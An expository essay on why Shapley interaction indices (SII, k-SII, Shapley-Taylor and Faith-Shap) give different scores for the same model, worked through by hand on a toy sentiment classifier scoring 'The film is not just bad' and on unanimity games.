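# Why Shapley interaction indices disagree about the same model

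## From a model's prediction to a game between features

A Shapley interaction index scores how much two or more input features act jointly on one prediction of a machine-learning model. It extends the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers now use Shapley values to explain predictions one feature at a time, which is sometimes not enough. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a page from the makers of shapiq, a Python package for computing these indices, gives the example of a model that predicts house prices in California. A house near San Francisco is expensive because of its location, which depends on both longitude and latitude. Shapley values give each coordinate a single number that combines its own effect with its share of the joint effect, so the two can't be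 separated.

The Shapley interaction index (SII), k-SII, the Shapley-Taylor index (STI) and Faith-Shap all score interactions between features. For the same model and input, they can give the same pair of features scores of different sizes, and sometimes of opposite signs. The reasons are mostly arithmetical, and a film review of a few words is enough to illustrate the tools needed to explain them.

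### Building the game

In cooperative game theory, a game is a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset, or coalition, of a set of players. If the players are a firm's employees, $v(S)$ might be the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ turn up. A model takes a complete input rather than a set of players, so somebody has to construct the game before using any Shapley method, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

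The construction fixes the model and one input. The $n$ features of that input are the players, and $N$ is the set of players. For a coalition $S$, the features in $S$ keep their actual values, the others count as absent, and $v(S)$ is the model's resulting output. So $v(N)$ is the ordinary prediction, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the baseline output, with every feature absent.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) does this for a BERT language model trained to judge sentiment, using the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Each of the six words is a player, so there are $2^6 = 64$ coalitions. The model's score was +0.98 with all six words present and −0.96 with "never" masked, which is reasonable because the remaining words mean that her acting fails to impress.

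Making a feature absent is called masking, and there are several ways to do it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces masked words in a text with a placeholder token and takes $v(S)$ to be the logit of the positive class, which is the classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability. For a model that writes an answer instead of choosing a label, the paper measures how probable the original answer remains when parts of the prompt are masked. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses a vector of zeros, an out-of-vocabulary word or, for numerical features, the average over the training data.

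A table of numbers has no natural blank, so absent features are usually either set to a fixed baseline value or averaged over. Averaging means running the model many times with different stand-ins for the absent features and taking the mean output. The stand-ins can come from the data at large (the marginal approach) or only from cases that fit the features still present (the conditional approach). If "years in work" is masked for a 20-year-old applicant, the marginal approach will sometimes run the model on a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. The conditional approach avoids that, but the distributions it needs are hard to estimate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the popular SHAP method, defines its values conditionally, though Chen and colleagues note that it suggested the marginal version for practical use. The choice of mask changes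 the game, so it can change the scores considerably.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features. It describes each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the results. The first two choices determine the game $v$, and an interaction index is only a way of summarising it, so a fair comparison between indices has to hold $v$ fixed.

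### The Shapley value

In the review "The film is not bad", the two players are "not" and "bad", while "The film is" always stays in place. The following classifier scores are invented, with higher numbers for more favourable reviews.

| Present | What the model reads | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | The film is … … | 1 |
| "not" | The film is not … | 0 |
| "bad" | The film is … bad | −2 |
| both words | The film is not bad | 3 |

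The prediction is 3 and the baseline output is 1, so there is a difference of 2 to explain. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the output when features are added one by one in random order. If "not" is added first, it changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. If it is added after "bad", it changes the output from −2 to 3, an effect of +5. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, 2. The effect of "bad" is −3 when it is added first and +3 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.

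For $n$ features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the effect of adding feature $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Much of the formula's appeal comes from four axioms:

- **Linearity.** If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the scores by it. An ensemble that averages two models therefore gets the average of their explanations, provided the masking is the same.
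- **Symmetry.** Two features that have the same effect on every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the prediction minus the baseline output.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Sobolev's encyclopaedia entry, *Shapley value*, gives Shapley's original list of three axioms, one of which covers both efficiency and dummy.

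But the score for "bad" is zero, which is also what a word would get if the model ignored it. This model does use "bad", which lowers the output by 3 when "not" is absent and raises it by 3 when "not" is present. Zero is the correct average of these two effects, but it doesn't show them.

### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

What the average hides is an interaction, and the discrete derivative measures it. For a pair of features $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $T$ that contains neither,

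$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is the effect of adding $j$ when $i is already present, minus the effect of adding $j$ when $i$ is absent. If the two features do not interact at $T$, the result is zero. For "not" and "bad", with $T$ empty, it is $3 - 0 - (-2) + 1 = 6$. Negation is the standard example of an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that it should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network needs fixing if no such interaction can be found in it.

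A group $S$ of any size has a discrete derivative too:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

The signs alternate with the size of $L$, so the effects of all smaller parts of $S$ cancel and only the joint effect remains. We can also build the derivative one feature at a time. For three features, it is the derivative for two of them with the third present, minus the derivative for the same two with the third absent.

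The derivative depends on $T$. Suppose the review is now "The film is not just bad", which is still negative, and "just" is a third player. Suppose also that "just" has an effect only when both of the other words are present, and that the full sentence scores −3. With "just" masked, the derivative for "not" and "bad" is 6, as before. With "just" present, it is $-3 - 0 - (-2) + 1 = 0$, because "not" no longer reverses "bad". The pair interacts strongly in one context and not at all in the other, so a single score for the pair has to combine 6 and 0.

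Möbius coefficients keep such things apart. The coefficient of a group $T$ is its discrete derivative at the empty coalition,

$$m(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L),$$

and it is the part of the game due to the features in $T$ acting together and to no smaller group. Adding the coefficients back up recovers the game exactly:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

In the three-word game, the nonzero coefficients are $m(\emptyset) = 1$, −1 for "not", −3 for "bad", 6 for the pair "not" and "bad", and −6 for all three words together. They sum to −3, the prediction. Masking a feature deletes every term that contains it and leaves the others unchanged. In Kang and colleagues' sentence on the acting, masking "never" moved the score from +0.98 to −0.96, so the terms containing "never" must add up to 1.94.

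Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, put the expansion in the language of elementary games. For each group $T$ there is a game that pays 1 when every member of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, called a unanimity game. Any game whatever is a sum of these, each multiplied by its $m(T)$. The Shapley value then has a second, simpler formula,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|},$$

in which every group's coefficient is divided equally among the group's members. "Bad" now gets $-3 + 6/2 - 6/3 = -2$; "not" gets 0 and "just" gets −2. The three add up to −4, which is the prediction of −3 minus the baseline output of 1.

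### Where the axioms stop working

Unanimity games also show why the four axioms allow only one set of scores for single features. The unanimity game for a set $T$ has value 1 when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never change the output, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to 1, so each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$. Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its scores too.

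An explanation can also score groups of features, up to some largest size $k$. With $k = 2$, it gives a main effect for each feature and a score for each pair. The axioms carry over, and Tsai and colleagues state them for groups. A group that contains a dummy feature scores zero, swapping one interchangeable feature for another in a group leaves the group's score unchanged, and efficiency now applies to the sum of the scores for all features and groups up to size $k$.

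The argument breaks at symmetry. In the unanimity game for three features, symmetry makes the three main effects equal to each other and the three pair scores equal to each other. It does not relate a main effect to a pair score. If $s$ is the score of each single feature and $p$ the score of each pair, all that efficiency adds is

$$3s + 3p = 1,$$

one equation with two unknowns. Any $s$ will do, with a $p$ to match.

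The table applies four such choices to "not just bad". All four leave the coefficients of single words and pairs where they are and differ only in how they divide the three-way coefficient of −6.

| Share of the −6 for each pair | Share for each word | "not" & "bad" | Each other pair | "not" | "bad" | "just" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −4 |
| −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
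| −3 | +1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| −7 | +5 | −1 | −7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | −4 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms and uses the same classifier, masking and eight outputs, yet the score for "not" and "bad" ranges from 6 to −1. Nobody would propose the index in the last row, but the axioms allow it. They even allow an index that gives each feature its ordinary Shapley value and every pair zero. That index is linear, symmetric and efficient, and it gives dummies zero, but it would be useless for finding interactions.

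The problem grows with the number of features. A game on six words has 64 Möbius coefficients, while an explanation with $k = 2$ reports only 22 numbers: the baseline output, six main effects and fifteen pair scores. The other 42 coefficients belong to groups of three or more words, and an index must either distribute the nonzero ones among the reported numbers or leave them out. Raising $k$ lets the explanation report larger groups directly, but it also makes the explanation longer, so fewer people will read all of it.

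Researchers have restored uniqueness by adding different requirements, and one of the resulting indices gives up efficiency. The added requirements are also easier to dispute than the original four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) mentions the criticism that the extra axiom behind SII exists only to make the answer unique, and Tsai and colleagues criticize the axiom on similar grounds.

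Suppose an auditor has a small model, evaluates every coalition and computes several of these indices exactly on the same game. Why do the scores still differ when there is no sampling error, and which should the auditor report?

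## How each index is defined

Linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom already settle most of what an interaction index can look like. In 1999 Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, proved that under these three axioms the score of a group $S$ must have the form

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} p_{|S|,|T|}\;\Delta_S v(T).$$

The score for a group $S$ is a weighted sum of the group's discrete derivatives over every coalition $T$ outside the group, with weights $p$ that depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $T$. Linearity makes the score a weighted sum of the $2^n$ outputs. If a feature in $S$ is a dummy, the score must be zero, so each pair of outputs that differ only in that feature must have opposite weights. This turns the sum of outputs into a sum of discrete derivatives. Symmetry then rules out weights that depend on which features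 are in $S$ and $T$.

Game theorists call an index of this form a cardinal interaction index. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) introduces a sampling method for the whole class and includes SII, k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap in it. These indices can therefore disagree only because their weights differ, and the weights of the efficient ones also depend on $k$.

Möbius coefficients make the choice of weights easier to see. The derivative $\Delta_S v(T)$ is the sum of the coefficients $m(S\cup L)$ for all $L\subseteq T$. Every cardinal index therefore gives $S$ a fixed fraction of $m(T)$ for each group $T$ that contains $S$, so stating these fractions defines the index.

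The review "The film is not just bad" is short enough to compute every index by hand. The coefficient for the pair "not" and "bad" is 6, and the coefficient for "not", "just" and "bad" together is −6. With $k=2$, each index needs a rule for handling the −6.

### The Shapley interaction index

The game theorist Guillermo Owen defined SII for pairs of players in 1972, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Grabisch extended it to larger groups, and he and Roubens then supplied the axioms. They thought that nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before, although they listed Owen's paper in their references. They objected that the Shapley value hides cooperation between players.

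The formula is

$$\text{SII}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\;\Delta_S v(T).$$

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. For the pair "not" and "bad", the derivative is 6 for the empty coalition and 0 for the coalition containing "just". Each of these two coalitions has a weight of one half, so the score is $(6+0)/2=3$. For each of the other two pairs, the derivative is 0 with the third word masked and −6 with it present, so the score is −3.

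In Möbius coefficients the formula is shorter:

$$\text{SII}(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

"Not" and "bad" get all of their own 6 and half of the −6, which is 3 again.

The recursive axiom distinguishes SII from other cardinal indices. For a pair, it requires the score to be the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. For a larger group, it requires the score to be that of the group without one member when that member is always present, minus the same score when that member is always absent. With "not" always present, "bad" changes the output by +3 if "just" is masked and by −3 if "just" is present, so its Shapley value is 0. With "not" always masked, "bad" lowers the output by 3 either way, so its Shapley value is −3. The score for "not" and "bad" is therefore $0-(-3)=3$.

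Grabisch and Roubens also give a second version of the axiom, which they prove equivalent to the first when the other three axioms hold. Suppose "not" and "bad" can only enter the review together, as one player. The Shapley value of this fused player should equal the value of "not" without "bad", plus the value of "bad" without "not", plus the interaction between them. The fused player raises the output by 2 if it comes before "just" and lowers it by 4 if it comes after, so its value is the average, −1. The separate values are −1 and −3, which add up to −4, so the interaction is again 3.

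SII is the only index that satisfies the three basic axioms and the recursive axiom while giving single features their Shapley values. If single features instead get their Banzhaf values, which are like Shapley values but weight every coalition equally, the recursive axiom leads to the Banzhaf interaction index.

Tsai and colleagues find the recursive axiom unnatural because it determines the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones only to guarantee a unique index. Fujimoto and colleagues also call it technical and "tailor-made", but they offer a better argument for the same index. They define a partnership as a group whose members have no effect until all of them are present. For example, a classifier's output might change when "San Francisco" is present but not when only "San" or only "Francisco" is, so the two words act as one. Their replacement axiom, reduced-partnership consistency,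 requires the pair's interaction score to equal the Shapley value that "San Francisco" would get as a single word. SII is the only cardinal index that satisfies this axiom, gives single features their Shapley values and uses weights that are probabilities (none negative, and summing to 1).

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that their axiom and the recursive one are equivalent when the index is linear and symmetric and handles dummy partnerships properly. Their axiom seems to me the best defence of SII, because it's hard to see why an explanation should depend on whether the software splits a name in two. It also explains the fractions in the Möbius form, because once $S$ is a single player, the group $T$ has only $|T|-|S|+1$ players to share $m(T)$ equally.

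The axiom is still a choice. The chaining index of Marichal and Roubens also gives single features their Shapley values but uses a different rule for partnerships. It assigns a pair two thirds of a three-way coefficient instead of half, so "not" and "bad" would score 2.

SII fails efficiency because its scores for single features already sum to the prediction minus the baseline, before any interaction scores are added. In the film review, the single-feature scores sum to −4, and the three pair scores add another −3. The term can mislead because the "efficiency" axiom in the characterizations of SII covers only the single features, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the failure as a serious defect that inflates interactions. Grabisch and Roubens did not have such a sum in mind. They held that interaction means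 something only for two or more players, and they assigned values to single players because the formula extends to them naturally.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted the best explanation that uses groups of up to $k$ features, with scores that sum to the total being explained, so they replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency. Because efficiency alone doesn't make the scores unique, they also added the interaction distribution axiom. It requires that in the unanimity game for a group $T$, which is a pure interaction among the members of $T$, every proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ members scores zero.

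With $k=2$, the axiom assigns none of the −6 to single words. Symmetry and efficiency then split it equally among the three pairs, adding −2 to each. The pair "not" and "bad" scores $6-2=4$, the other two pairs score −2 each, and the single words keep their coefficients of −1, −3 and 0.

In general, a group smaller than $k$ scores $m(S)$, its discrete derivative at the empty coalition. For a group of exactly $k$ features,

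$$\text{STI}(S)=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}}.$$

The binomial coefficient on the right is the number of groups of size $k$ inside $T$, which share $m(T)$ equally.

The original definition uses random orderings, like the Shapley value. For a group of size $k$, it averages a discrete derivative over all orderings, taken each time at the set of features that come before every member of the group. "Just" comes before both "not" and "bad" in a third of the orderings. The derivative is 0 in those and 6 in the others, so the average is 4. SII differs only in that it first merges the group into a single artificial player. "Just" then comes before the pair in half of the orderings instead of a third, so the score is 3 instead of 4.

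The "Taylor" in the name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. Suppose each of the three words is present independently with probability $x$. The expected output is then

$$g(x)=1-4x+6x^2-6x^3,$$

because each Möbius coefficient counts only when all the words in its group are present. At $x=0$ the review is fully masked, and at $x=1$ it is complete. Expanding around 0 gives a first-order term of $-4x$, and −4 is the sum of the STI main effects. With $k=2$ the expansion stops there. The remainder at $x=1$ is $6-6=0$, which is the sum of the pair scores, $4-2-2$. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the match holds group by group: scores below order $k$ are terms of the Taylor series, and scores of order $k$ make up its remainder.

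They defend their axiom on the grounds that it keeps higher-order interactions out of lower-order scores. A main effect then has a plain meaning, and an auditor can check it by running the model twice, once on the fully masked input and once with that feature restored. They concede that the scores of order $k$ mix interactions of many sizes. Raising $k$ narrows the mixture but makes the explanation longer.

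Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom favours the largest groups far too much. Scores below order $k$ measure effects only in the context of the empty coalition, so the scores of order $k$ must account for everything else. For example, the main effect of "just" is 0 because adding the word to an otherwise masked review changes nothing, although adding it to "The film is not bad" takes the output from 3 to −3. Only the pair scores reflect that change.

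### k-SII

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) defines "n-Shapley Values", which keep SII for the largest groups and correct the scores of the smaller ones so that all the scores add up to the correct total. Lundberg and colleagues had already done this for pairs, and the paper extends it to any order. The $n$ in the name is the maximum order, written $k$ here.

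With $k=2$, each pair keeps its SII score, and the main effect of a feature is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores:

$$\Phi_i=\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\text{SII}(\{i,j\}).$$

The formula subtracts half of a pair's score from each of its two members, so the total falls by exactly the amount that the pairs had added. "Not" has a Shapley value of 0 and pair scores of 3 and −3, which cancel, so its main effect stays at 0. "Bad" stays at −2 because its pair scores also cancel. "Just" has a Shapley value of −2 and two pair scores of −3, so its main effect is $-2+3=1$. All six scores now sum to −4.

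For larger $k$ the correction proceeds one order at a time. A group of size $k$ gets its SII score, and a smaller group gets

$$\Phi^{k}_S=\Phi^{k-1}_S+B_{k-|S|}\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\|S|+|K|=k}}\text{SII}(S\cup K).$$

The $B$'s are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin $B_0=1$, $B_1=-\tfrac12$, $B_2=\tfrac16$, $B_3=0$. Bordt and von Luxburg use them because they are the coefficients that make the scores add up at every order.

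Going from $k=2$ to $k=3$ in the film review adds the three-word group, whose SII score is −6. Each pair changes by $-\tfrac12$ of that score, or +3, so "not" and "bad" rise from 3 to 6 and the other pairs from −3 to 0. Each single word changes by a sixth of it, or −1, which takes "not" to −1, "bad" to −3 and "just" to 0. The resulting scores are the Möbius coefficients, as they are in every game once $k$ reaches the number of features. k-SII therefore runs from Shapley values at $k=1$ to a complete decomposition of the prediction when $k$ equals the number of features.

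The Möbius form for any $k$ is

$$\Phi^k_S=m(S)+\sum_{\substack{T\supset S\\|T|>k}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-|S|}\binom{|T|-|S|}{j}\frac{B_j}{|T|-|S|+1-j}\right]m(T).$$

With $k=2$, the bracket is $1/(|T|-1)$ for a pair and $1/|T|-1/2$ for a single feature. The single-feature value is negative when $T$ has three or more features, so each interaction of that size shifts the main effects of its features in the direction opposite to its own sign.

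k-SII has no extra axiom of its own. The case for its largest groups is the case for SII, and the case for the rest is that the scores add up. Dhamdhere and colleagues had considered the same correction for pairs in 2020 and disliked it, because subtracting inflated pair scores can leave a main effect with the wrong sign. The score of +1 for "just" shows what they meant. Adding "just" changes the output by 0 in three contexts and by −6 in the fourth, so it never raises the output, and no average of its effects could be positive. The +1 makes sense only as a correction to the two pair scores of −3, and a reader who looks at main effects alone will misread it.

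### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues started from a different property of the Shapley value. If we try to predict the output for every coalition by adding up one number per feature, the Shapley values are the best such numbers under a certain weighted least-squares criterion. Faith-Shap keeps the criterion and allows numbers for groups as well. It chooses the scores $E(T)$ that minimize

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}E(T)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

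subject to an exact fit at the empty coalition and at the full input. The inner sum includes the baseline score $E(\emptyset)$. The exact fit at the full input is the efficiency axiom in another form.

With three words, the kernel $\mu$ gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight, and the regression reduces to one unknown. Scores for words and pairs can reproduce everything in the review except the three-way −6. If $x$ of it goes to each word, $-2-x$ must go to each pair. The fit is off by $x$ for every one-word coalition and by $2-x$ for every two-word coalition. The total squared error is proportional to $3x^2+3(2-x)^2$, which is smallest at $x=1$. So −3 goes to each pair, and "not" and "bad" score 3. STI corresponds to $x=0$, which fits the one-word coalitions exactly and misses each two-word coalition by 2.

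These are the same six scores as k-SII gives. With $k=2$ the two indices treat a three-way interaction identically, and they start to differ when an interaction involves four features. In general, a group of $s$ features scores its own Möbius coefficient, plus a fraction of the coefficient of every group of $t>k$ features that contains it. That fraction is

$$(-1)^{k-s}\;\frac{(k+s-1)!}{(s-1)!\,(k-s)!}\cdot\frac{(t-1)!\,(t-s-1)!}{(t-k-1)!\,(t+k-1)!}.$$

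With $k=2$, a pair receives $6/(t(t+1))$ of each larger coefficient, and a single feature receives $-2(t-2)/(t(t+1))$. Groups of size $k$ also have a formula in discrete derivatives:

$$E(S)=\frac{(2k-1)!}{((k-1)!)^2}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{(k+|T|-1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+k-1)!}\;\Delta_S v(T).$$

For smaller groups, Fumagalli and colleagues note that nobody has found a simple formula of this kind.

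The uniqueness theorem covers every index that such a regression can produce under some choice of weights. Symmetry requires the weights to depend only on coalition size, and efficiency requires an exact fit on the empty and full coalitions. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only the kernel above. With $k=1$, the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

Tsai and colleagues argue that Faith-Shap is a more natural extension than its rivals because it only extends to groups what Shapley values already do for single features. It is also practical to check, since anyone can add up the scores for a masked input and compare the sum with the model's output. But the restriction to regressions is an assumption that helps single out this index, as the recursive axiom does for SII, and the best fit depends on the kernel. If every coalition gets equal weight, including the empty one and the full input, the best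 fit is a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which isn't efficient. The axioms determine the Faith-Shap kernel regardless of which masked inputs matter to an auditor.

### The axioms side by side

The table follows the one in Tsai and colleagues' paper, with a row for k-SII and a column for the effect of $k$. It leaves out linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, which all six indices satisfy. "Merging" stands for generalized 2-efficiency, the axiom behind the two Banzhaf indices. This axiom requires that when two players merge into one, the merged player's score is the sum of their separate scores.

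| Index | Efficiency | Recursive | Interaction distribution | Merging | Best weighted fit | Do scores change with $k$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| STI | yes | no | yes | no | no | until $k$ exceeds the group's size |
| k-SII | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
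| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The "no" for k-SII under best weighted fit follows from the uniqueness theorem. k-SII satisfies the four basic axioms, so if it always came from a regression of this kind, it would have to equal Faith-Shap, but the two differ when there are four-way interactions.

The last column matters in practice because a pair score from any of the efficient indices means little unless the report also states $k$. "Not" and "bad" score 4 under STI with $k=2$ and 6 with $k=3$. Under k-SII and Faith-Shap, they score 3 with $k=2$ and 6 with $k=3$. Under SII, they score 3 for every $k$.

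If "just" is present with the probability $x$ from the Taylor series, the expected derivative for "not" and "bad" is $6(1-x)$. All the indices compute their pair score by averaging this line over $x$ from 0 to 1, but with different weights. SII and k-SII weight every $x$ equally and give 3. STI uses the weight $2(1-x)$, which favours heavily masked reviews, and gives 4. Faith-Shap uses $6x(1-x)$, which favours half-masked reviews, and gives 3. SII and Faith-Shap agree here because any weighting that is symmetric around one half gives the same average on a straight line.

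In every game, the efficient indices also agree on each feature's total, which is its main effect plus an equal share of the score of every group it belongs to. These totals satisfy the four original axioms, so they must be the Shapley values. This holds for k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap, and Bordt and von Luxburg use it in their bar charts of k-SII, where the pieces of each bar sum to the feature's Shapley value. "Just" gets $0-2=-2$ from STI and $1-3=-2$ from the other two.

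## One interaction shared by three or more features

In "not just bad", the indices disagreed about a single coefficient, the −6 that belongs to all three words together. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare STI with SII on a model with the same structure and simpler numbers:

$$F(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Each feature adds 1 by itself, and the model adds another $c$ when all three are present. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for each feature, 0 for each pair and $c$ for the triple, so any disagreement between the indices comes from $c$.

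With $k=2$, STI leaves the main effects at 1 and splits $c$ equally, so each pair scores $c/3$. SII gives each pair $c/2$, because the pair's discrete derivative is 0 with the third feature masked and $c$ with it present. The Shapley value of each feature is $1+c/3$, so its main effect under k-SII with $k=2$, or 2-SII for short, is

$$1+\frac c3-\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac c2\right)=1-\frac c6.$$

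Faith-Shap gives the same scores as 2-SII, as it did for the film review.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | $1+c/3$ | $c/2$ | $3+5c/2$ |
| 2-SII and Faith-Shap | $1-c/6$ | $c/2$ | $3+c$ |
| STI | $1$ | $c/3$ | $3+c$ |

Dhamdhere and colleagues mistakenly print the corrected main effect as $1-c/3$. The three main effects and three pair scores must sum to the prediction minus the baseline, which is $3+c$. The pair scores sum to $3c/2$, which leaves $3-c/2$ for the main effects, or $1-c/6$ each. With the printed value, the six scores would sum to $3+c/2$.

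Because of the slip, they wrongly say that the main effects become negative once $c$ is larger than 3. This happens only when $c$ is larger than 6. At $c=4$, the main effect is $1/3$, not $-1/3$. Their objection still holds, because adding a feature never lowers the output when $c$ is positive.

They also say that we would expect main effects of 1 and an equal split of $c$ among the pairs, which is what STI gives. But this expectation applies the interaction distribution axiom to one example, so it isn't separate evidence for the axiom. Someone who wants scores that predict the output for masked inputs would expect different scores. Over the six partly masked inputs, the STI scores have a total squared error of $c^2/3$, and the Faith-Shap scores have half that.

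### Interactions of any size

Real models can have interactions among many more than three features. The simplest case is a model that outputs 1 when $t$ particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. This is called a unanimity game, and every other game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games.

Suppose each feature is present with probability $x$. Two of the $t$ features interact only when the other $t-2$ are all present, so the expected derivative for the pair is $x^{t-2}$. The indices average this over $x$ with the weights given in the previous section:

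$$\text{SII and 2-SII:}\quad \int_0^1 x^{t-2}\,dx=\frac1{t-1}$$

$$\text{STI:}\quad \int_0^1 2(1-x)\,x^{t-2}\,dx=\frac{2}{t(t-1)}$$

$$\text{Faith-Shap:}\quad \int_0^1 6x(1-x)\,x^{t-2}\,dx=\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$$

For the efficient indices, the main effects and pair values must sum to 1, so the $t$ equal main effects make up the difference between 1 and the total over the $t(t-1)/2$ pairs. Each main effect is $1/t-1/2$ for 2-SII, 0 for STI, and $-2(t-2)/(t(t+1))$ for Faith-Shap.

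| $t$ | Index | Each main effect | Each pair | Total of main effects | Total of pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 3 | STI | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | STI | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 | 9/5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2-SII | −2/5 | 1/9 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
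| 10 | STI | 0 | 1/45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Faith-Shap | −8/55 | 3/55 | −16/11 | 27/11 | 1 |

Plain SII gives the same pair scores as 2-SII and gives each single feature a score of $1/t$. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on training additive models to produce Shapley values, tabulates these weights up to $t=20$, and its values for SII, 2-SII and STI match those here.

The efficiency sum is a useful check on published formulas. For example, the general formula for k-SII in Bordt and von Luxburg has a misprinted binomial coefficient, although the line before it in their proof is correct. For $t=3$, the misprint changes the main effect from −1/6 to +1/12, so the scores sum to 1.75 instead of 1.

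At $t=3$ the pair scores are fairly close, but at $t=10$ the 2-SII score is five times the STI score. The three sets of scores also give quite different estimates of the model's output on masked inputs. With five of the ten features present, the true output is 0. Adding up the scores for those five features and their ten pairs gives 0.22 for STI, −0.18 for Faith-Shap and −0.89 for 2-SII. With nine present, the true output is still 0, and the sums are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40. 2-SII is the closest of the three here, but it has large errors on half-masked inputs.

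### When the indices agree

Tsai and colleagues define the order of a game as the size of the largest group with a nonzero Möbius coefficient. The cross model has order 3 unless $c$ is zero, and the two-player game for "The film is not bad" has order 2.

Every efficient index in this comparison gives a group $S$ of up to $k$ features a score of the form

$$m(S)+\sum_{\substack{T\supset S\\|T|>k}} w(|S|,|T|,k)\,m(T).$$

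The indices differ only in their weights $w$. If the game has order k or lower, every $m(T)$ in the sum is zero, and the score is $m(S)$ whatever the weights. So k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients and agree with each other. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for all three indices. Kang and colleagues note it for Faith-Shap, and Dhamdhere and colleagues note in a footnote that SII and STI give the same interaction scores when a function has no interactions among more than two features.

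Plain SII agrees only for groups of exactly $k$ features. Its formula shares out the coefficient of every group larger than $S$, including groups that already have their own scores in the explanation. In "The film is not bad" with $k=2$, the efficient indices all give −1 to "not", −3 to "bad" and 6 to the pair. SII also gives the pair 6, but gives "not" and "bad" their Shapley values of 2 and 0.

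Every definitional disagreement among the efficient indices therefore comes from interactions of more than $k$ features. If two of them differ on an input, with the same game and the same $k$, only those larger groups need to be examined to find out why.

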